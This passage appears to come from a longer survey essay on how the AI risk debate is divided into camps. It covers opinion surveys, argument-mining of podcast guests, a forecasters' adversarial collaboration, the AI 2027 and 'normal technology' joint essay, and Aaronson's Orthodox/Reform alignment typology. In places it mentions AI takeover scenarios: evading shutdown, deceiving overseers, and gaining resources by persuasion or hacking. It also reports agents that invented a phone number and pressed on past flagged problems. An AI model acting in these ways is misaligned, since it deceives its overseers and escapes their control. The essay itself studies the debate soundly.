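Some statistical methods do sort people. Latent class analysis, for example, looks for hidden groups whose members give similar patterns of answers, and researchers choose the number of groups that best fits the data. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applied it to 2024 data on American adults and identified four groups, which differed in more than their level of worry. The "Extreme Alarm" group was the most concerned about AI and the most distrustful, but the "Moderate Skeptics" were more sceptical of AI driving. Even the least worried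 group was ambivalent, so none of the groups corresponded to the boosters.

This is better evidence for groups than a correlation network is, but it does not support the usual camps. The study found four groups, whereas most typologies of the AI debate suggest two or three, and its subjects were ordinary adults, most of whom have probably never heard of the camps. Latent class analysis can also produce several classes when opinion varies continuously.

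### What opposing arguments disagree about

If beliefs about AI tend to go together, values might explain why, since people who care about different things might disagree about everything else as a result. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this idea in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews scientists and technology executives. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

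They used language models to take the guests' arguments apart. Two models worked independently, and a third compared their results with the transcript summaries and made the final decision. The models identified 1,943 conclusions about AI and listed the premises behind each, including premises that the speaker had left unstated. Every premise belonged to one of five types:

- a definition
- a claim about current facts
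- a forecast
- a claim about what causes what
- a judgement about what is desirable

The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic. For each point where two arguments conflicted, they checked whether the conflict would disappear if the speakers settled some other point. If not, it counted as a root disagreement.

Two of the guests were the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to Field, LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% and Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. On the podcast, LeCun said that people would have AI assistants to block manipulative AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, and that new discoveries would spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would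 have to run for a century or more without a bug.

Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present, so a typology that assigned them opposite values would misdescribe both.

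Across all the arguments about existential risk, about two-thirds of root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. The table shows the share for each type of premise. The figure in brackets is the expected share if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
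| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

The debate about jobs is mostly about whether new work will replace the old, as it has after earlier inventions. Values matter more in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for a third of the disagreements, compared with 11% of root disagreements about existential risk and 7% of those about jobs. For example, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits, but he doubted whether comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as comfort from a human one. However, the companionship debate included only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so its higher share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

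Optimists and pessimists often did not contradict each other. On existential risk, 82% of the opposing pairs of conclusions were incompatible, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. Someone who says AI companions comfort lonely people and someone who says they weaken friendships may both be right. A typology that put them in opposite camps would create false polarization.

Some guests reached both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. For this reason, Koçak and colleagues set aside 40 pairings on existential risk, 18 on jobs and 14 on relationships. Some of these guests appeared in more than one episode, so they may have changed their minds in between.

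An early abstract of *Why They Disagree* contrasted "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives. The revised analysis labels each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, which is fairer to guests with mixed views because it doesn't require anyone to be pessimistic about everything. It still leaves open whether these beliefs come in packages, because Koçak and colleagues studied the three topics separately and did not report whether guests who feared extinction also feared unemployment.

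The method may also underestimate conflicts over values. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers, and one host chose all the guests.

Even so, the central dispute about existential risk looks much like the one Field found. Koçak and colleagues describe it as a dispute over whether people design AI and can therefore control it, or whether it develops in ways they cannot foresee. This is close to the distinction between "tool" and "agent", and to the root disagreement Bristow and colleagues identified.

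### Forecasters who tried to change each other's minds

The best case for coherent worldviews comes from an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 22 participants from opposite sides of the debate, who spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The institute published the results in 2024.

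The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and two specialists. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

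Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely moved towards each other. The concerned group's median fell to 20% and the sceptics' rose to 0.12%. Several concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics told them.

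The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute, that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

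The rest seemed to depend on more general assumptions. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. These assumptions affect how someone interprets almost any evidence about AI, so they could fairly be called worldviews. There was also a social element, as Converse would have expected, since a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

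But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Two groups chosen from opposite ends of a range will look like two camps even if most people are in the middle, so the project shows that such worldviews exist but not how common they are.

The groups' forecasts were also much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. Some sceptics considered even a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high. One objected to the group names because they had thought of themselves as concerned about the risk before the project classed them as a sceptic.

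### Optimists who fear catastrophe

Larger surveys include the people in the middle. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This group, about a third of everyone surveyed, is hard to classify as either doomers or boosters. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

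The researchers' views on speed did not divide them into two camps either. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster", while the other 79% chose the current speed or a slightly slower or faster one.

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and opinion may have changed with it. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

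The panel's next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about disasters. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. For a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in 2023, were more hopeful than the experts about AI's overall effect but thought a serious accident or attack more likely.

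These answers come from two rounds and cover different periods, so we can't tell from them exactly how many people are both hopeful and worried. The April and May round gives firmer evidence of mixed views. In that round, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems and 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, so at least 41% expected both.

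People are also less certain than camp labels imply. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typology represents only the differences between people, so it cannot describe someone who finds both sides' forecasts plausible.

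Some opinions that typologies assign to one camp are now too common to identify its members. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. The questions and samples differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But if most researchers want to slow development, knowing that someone does is little help in guessing whether they expect extinction.

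People can also agree about a danger while disagreeing about the forecast behind it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

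People who work on AI safety also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024, all of whom accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's future. Seven broadly believed the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Some thought that campaigning for a pause had been a mistake. An outsider might call all 17 doomers and guess wrongly what they thought about the takeover story and the pause campaign.

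### Tendencies or groups

All this supports the claim that beliefs about AI risk tend to go together. People who think AI will remain a controllable tool are more likely than others to consider the risks overstated and to want AGI soon, and the link makes sense. The evidence that people divide into camps is much weaker. The clearest pair of opposed groups comes from the 2023 collaboration, whose organisers had recruited the members because they disagreed. Studies of co-authorship find separate groups of researchers, but they record who works together, not what they believe.

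A defender of camps could reply that surveys of ordinary researchers cover the wrong people, because a small number of committed people do most of the arguing. Like Converse's political elites, those who write and campaign about AI may have more tightly linked beliefs than everyone else. If so, a typology that describes them well could still describe almost everyone else badly. The podcast guests are the closest thing to a sample of these committed people, and even some of them drew both hopeful and gloomy conclusions about the same risk.

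A better test would be to ask the same experts about open models, biased hiring software and the moral status of AI. If camps exist, people with an even mixture of answers should be rarer than people who mostly give one side's answers. If beliefs only tend to go together, people with an even mixture should be at least as common as they are in the eight-belief example.

One survey cannot show whether the tendencies are growing stronger. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now mainly about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity and value, which evidence would do less to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to check whether the correlations between answers are rising, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first round of its panel in 2025 and the round in April and May 2026.

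## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Surveys can show which beliefs about AI tend to go together, but not whether it is a mistake to mix them. In September 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it is risky to mix their own view of AI's future, "AI as Normal Technology", with the rival view in "AI 2027", which was published two weeks before theirs. Two months later they and their rivals published an essay on the points they agreed on, some of which events have already tested.

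### Two texts from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after he broke with OpenAI in mid-2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. It runs from 2025 to the end of 2027 and makes many specific predictions. As Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recall in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster.

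Narayanan and Kapoor described a much slower future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word allows for large effects. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from getting people and organisations to use them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect AI's largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

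The two texts came out at about the same time by coincidence, but readers soon treated them as opposites. Joshua Rothman contrasted them in *The New Yorker*. The Ezra Klein Show introduced *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), its interview with Narayanan, by asking whether AI is an "alien mind" or something more normal.

### The case for keeping a package whole

Many people had looked for a position between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that this is surprisingly hard. They argue that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary, reading of evidence and predictions reinforce each other. The two works also rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so combining parts of each risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They accept that, for the same reason, if they are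 wrong they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

Some mixtures of beliefs would be inconsistent. For example, a person could not be right both that testing and approving a new drug will still take ten years, whatever AI can do, and that AI will have cured most diseases within five.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best illustration of the gap between worldviews is a dispute with Scott Alexander about forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody gained anything from making the most accurate forecasts possible, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor read this several times and still could not work out where he disagreed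 with them. By human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, so the limits of the unaided brain don't affect their prediction. They also think forecasting differs from chess, because huge amounts of computation add little once a skilled team has made good use of the available data.

The example shows that the two sides used the same phrase to mean different things. That is a good reason to define terms before arguing, but it doesn't show that the beliefs on either side depend on one another. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing an AI system with a team of forecasters who use software. A reader could accept either result without changing their mind about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

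Disputes about the present give the argument better support. People who think that AI is spreading at record speed often cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a chatbot is different from changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor write that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out. If people's general outlook decides which of these figures they find persuasive, then the parts of a worldview do support each other. Critics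 of camps worry about this because new evidence then no longer brings people closer to agreement.

Later in the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor weaken their case for treating their views as a package. Their economic argument is that more capable AI will not by itself remove the obstacles to adopting it. Their safety argument is that people can control AI even if nobody solves alignment, and that this does not seem particularly hard. They say that the two arguments overlap little and that someone can coherently accept one without the other. A person can therefore consistently expect slow economic change and fear that a badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe, a position somewhere between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology".

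The two arguments share a few premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible. Someone who rejects that premise cannot simply keep the rest of the framework, so the warning about hodgepodges is persuasive here. But neither that warning nor the survey evidence, which shows that beliefs are linked but often mixed, justifies sorting people by inferring their views on safety from their views on the economy.

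### A name that misleads

Commentators often call Narayanan and Kapoor sceptics. The two object that people could think so only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble". Their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and they say their expectations for AI's effects on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. They suggest that people looking for a moderate position may find that *AI as Normal Technology* already is one. Marcus accepted the word "skeptic" and disputed the beliefs Newton attached to it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor reject the word as well.

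Narayanan and Kapoor caused some of the confusion themselves. Their previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, as was their newsletter until September 2025. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted a phrase that made the contrast with superintelligence obvious. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend work they like, admired the label as a catchphrase and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* attributes the original's continued popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Some critics of the technology dislike the name too. The education writer Audrey Watters titled a November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

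Some supporters have also misread the label, and evidently joined the camp without knowing its central claim. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They predict that AI's effects will arrive slowly even if its abilities keep improving fast, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

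### Eleven points of agreement

The magazine Asterisk published the two groups' joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on its blog in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the authors together and wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

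The idea came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor spent it looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop's official report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It describes how participants with strong views on how far AI would automate AI research tended to cluster into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Both accounts can be true, because people who agree about the next two or three years can still expect very different decades after that.

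The essay's first five points are mostly forecasts, and the other six are mostly about policy. The table shows what the authors agreed on and what they still disagreed about.

| Shared point | Condition or remaining dispute |
|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | |
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade | Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it, and think a slower route might still fit their framework |
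| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much a benchmark score reveals about real work |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | When the failures will end: probably within ten years, or much later |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important follows soon afterwards |
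| **Policies** | |
| Nobody has solved alignment, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| AI should not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it one day, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should accept transparency rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers | None stated |
| Governments need their own AI expertise | None stated |
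| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement can produce such a jump |

The authors define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. This makes the second point nearly true by definition. It still commits Narayanan and Kapoor to accepting that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is built and in use within a decade. They think this is unlikely because, in their view, strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone and would need a long period of learning from the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

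People can agree on every conditional statement of this kind and still expect different futures. Suppose two people both put the chance of a normal decade at 95% if nobody builds strong AGI and at 5% if somebody does. One of them gives strong AGI a 5% chance of arriving in that time and the other gives it 70%. Their overall chances of a normal decade are

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% for the first person, and

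0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32% for the second.

The essay did not close a gap of this sort between the two views. *AI 2027* considered strong AGI more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

The word "probably" also allowed for different levels of confidence. Everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Someone with a median of 2030 may see a substantial chance of strong AGI before 2029, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not.

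Those medians also show that a title is a poor guide to what its authors believe. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other two authors' medians were 2031. They considered the scenario plausible but expected slower progress.

Even so, the essay fits poorly with the argument about packages. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the *AI 2027* team kept asking them to describe particular future years, a request they thought made sense only within that team's worldview, but in November they signed dated forecasts with the same people. They had also said that moderated conversation worked much better than exchanging written rebuttals, and Carlini's role suggests they were right.

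### The forecasts a year later

Some of the shared forecasts look accurate so far. In May 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI models had begun to saturate most major benchmarks. They also had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where the right login details were and gave Apple an invented phone number. The joint essay had predicted this mixture of high scores and odd lapses.

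The forecast about science has done much worse. The authors expected that in early 2029 the world would look basically as it did in 2025 and that AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". De Toffoli and Duede list AI's mathematical results from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of solutions to other open problems in October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, more than two years before the forecast's date.

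A defender of the forecast could emphasize the word "independently". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news) reports that Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof was a joint discovery, but human guidance is a harder explanation to apply to hundreds of results in a single month.

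Another defense is that a proof may not count as "science", because a computer can check it, while a new theory of disease is much harder to check. De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, but the forecast was about what AI would discover, not what people would understand.

AI still struggles with research that a computer cannot check. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers on AI, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work and unambiguously rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data. When their own automated reviews pointed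 out problems, they added caveats and carried on. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and also that they are known for a position in the debate. The forecast has therefore failed for mathematics, and the evidence that it holds for open-ended research is thin.

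The agreement about strong AGI did not last either. During 2026, the AI Futures Project kept shortening its forecasts. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and an August update made further small changes. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

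In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until five months later. A preliminary estimate from July had put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 75% of the predicted pace. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

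The update reports that all its authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. That milestone closely resembles strong AGI, so those at the upper end of the range can no longer think strong AGI unlikely before 2029. The update was published in a hurry and warns that its modelling might contain errors. Much of the change also rests on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

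### Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold to their framework, but they now state its limits more prominently. In 2025, they wrote that their core argument held even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

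Narayanan also sorted people into camps in the same talk. He described two narratives, in which AI either replaces what people do or amplifies it, and told his audience that each of them had to decide "which camp we're in, or where on this spectrum we're in". His reason was practical, since someone who expects to be replaced in a few years may try to get rich quickly, while someone who expects to be amplified should build skills. By allowing for a spectrum, he left more room for middle positions than he and Kapoor had in their guide.

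In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published a typology of their own in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper announced a research organisation called STABL and placed it on a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. "Technological determinists" take only the first seriously. According to the paper, this group includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously, and its founders blame the shortage of such thinking for polarization between the other two groups.

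The chart sorts people more carefully than a single line from doomers to sceptics would, and its authors acknowledge that other organisations share their corner. They also put themselves in the corner for people who overlook nothing. The *AI 2027* authors, whom the article does not name, would be hard to place on the chart. They expect superintelligence to overcome bottlenecks, but they agreed in the joint essay that bottlenecks would keep AI's spread gradual until strong AGI arrived.

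### The missing indicators

The joint essay ended by saying that the two groups were working together on measurements that would show which future was coming. The AI Futures Project's list of posts from December 2025 to October 2026 contains no such joint work. The closest project is CRUX, which ran the App Store test and began with 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI. They include Narayanan, Kapoor and two organisers of the CSET workshop, but none of the *AI 2027* authors.

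Each side has measured what is important under its own theory. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its shorter timelines, based largely on how much AI speeds up research inside one company. On the same day, Kapoor and his co-founders cited the rejected research papers as evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Toner and colleagues had warned that new data might not settle the matter, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works.

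The two sides may still have found a crux. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI is advancing quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they doubt this will be enough to produce explosive progress, because so much research has results that are hard to check. Repeating the test with the unpublished papers on newer models would help show who is right, especially if people from the AI Futures Project helped design it. Kirgis and colleagues say they would welcome such "adversarial collaborators".

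### When both sides are wrong

The agreement in the joint essay may be weaker evidence than it looks, even though opponents have every reason to look for each other's mistakes. Its writers had all seen the same public results by the autumn of 2025, and those results had recently led the *AI 2027* team to push their dates back. The writers were also looking for sentences that everyone could sign, a process that removes extreme claims, including any that turn out to be true.

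Most other people made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. According to Yudkowsky, one week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters were still predicting it for 2035. A typology that recorded only where the camps differed would not have shown this error, because the camps shared it.

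The shared policies have aged better than the shared forecasts because measures like audits and government expertise are useful whether strong AGI arrives in 2028 or never. But these policies cover less and less of what one side now wants. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause AI development or substantially slow its pace, ideally followed by an international agreement. None of the eleven points mentions a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their original essay that such drastic measures could do great harm if AI is a normal technology.

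## Two attempts to divide the AI safety community in two

Two well-known scientists who work on AI safety have each published a way to divide the field, which outsiders often treat as a single camp. In 2022 Scott Aaronson sorted people by their beliefs about how AI might become dangerous. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark sorted them by whether they wanted companies to race towards superintelligence. Each man favoured one of the groups he described, and both drew objections from people who shared many of their worries.

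### Orthodox and Reform

Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment* during a year at OpenAI, in reply to critics who call AI alignment a modern religion, with prophets and an end of the world. He answered that technology, unlike a god, advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He added that if alignment was a religion, it had grown large enough to have a Reform branch as well as an Orthodox one, as Judaism does. His model of the Orthodox branch was Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. He thought that a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies were Reform, and he listed eight differences between the branches.

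| | Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What decides humanity's fate? | A few elite engineers, over the next decade or two | AI together with war, climate and politics, which all affect each other |
| 2 | Is public outreach worthwhile? | Not very, because most people can't understand the problem | Yes, it is close to a moral duty |
| 3 | What is the main danger? | An AI that deceives people while pursuing strange goals of its own | Bad people using AI as a weapon, at least as much |
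| 4 | Should researchers study existing systems? | They have limited interest in this | Yes, it is one of the only ways to find out which ideas work |
| 5 | How fast will disaster come? | An AI turns from harmless-looking to murderous in hours or days | Slowly, so that informed people see it coming for decades but can't agree to stop it |
| 6 | Should someone take a drastic step (a "pivotal act") to stop anyone building a dangerous AI? | They discuss this a lot | They fear it would cause the disaster |
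| 7 | What about mainstream science? | It is too slow, so they reject its norms | Safety researchers need its support |
| 8 | How powerful is pure intelligence? | A superintelligence could work out how to seize whatever it needs | It would also need electricity, machines and probably human allies |

Rows 1, 3, 5 and 8 are mostly about what will happen, and the others are about what to do. Aaronson was therefore suggesting that people's forecasts and strategies go together, and row 5 helps to explain why they might. A few months later he told Filan (2023), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed if AI did jump from harmless to secretly plotting against everyone. He found it more plausible that AIs would learn to deceive gradually and do it badly at first, which would give researchers something to study. Anyone who expects the sudden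 jump has less reason to experiment on today's systems or to wait for mainstream science.

Row 2 fits the pattern less well. One reader of Aaronson's blog complained that the list split real clusters of opinion instead of separating them from each other, because many people who don't think humanity is doomed are also wary of public campaigning. The Orthodox side of this row is now out of date, because in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

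The most detailed reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*. He defended the Orthodox position as his own, so he accepted the label, but he accepted only half of the description. He thought rows 1 to 4 were lopsided but basically right, and rows 5 to 8 were unfair:

- Even Yudkowsky had often mentioned much longer periods than hours or days, such as six months.
- Orthodox people also fear that a pivotal act would go wrong, but they expect somebody to build a dangerous AI if nobody acts.
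- They would love to have mainstream science on their side, but they doubt it will change quickly enough.
- They know that an AI needs electricity and machines, and they think a clever one could get them by pretending to be nice, persuading people or hacking.

Aaronson thanked him but called these points quibbles. This is fair for the last one, since both men agree that an AI would need physical resources and differ on how hard they would be to get. It is less fair for pivotal acts, because a reader of the original list would think that Orthodox people were unworried by the risks of such an act, when they weigh those risks against something they consider worse.

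Still, their exchange was more informative than the list. The rough typology prompted someone it described to correct it, and the correction made the disagreement clearer. According to row 3, AI in the hands of bad people would threaten humanity "much earlier" than AI acting alone. Kokotajlo guessed that the gap would be about a year, with perhaps a 5% chance that people would destroy the world during it, while Aaronson guessed decades. To settle the argument about speed, Aaronson also proposed calling a change sudden if it takes a year or less and not sudden if it takes a decade or more.

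Aaronson's own forecast shows that "Reform" implies little about how alarmed a person is. He put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six or higher and thought AI would more likely than not play a part, which many people would call a doomer's forecast.

Another reader suggested that people count their own answers, and reported five Reform answers, two Orthodox and one that was neither. The forum reader whose answers split six to two was also responding to this list. As the eight-belief example showed, such splits are common whether or not beliefs come in packages, so neither tally refutes Aaronson. The tallies do show that a person can be mostly Reform and still reject the Reform view of public outreach or mainstream science.

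### Religious names and an author who takes sides

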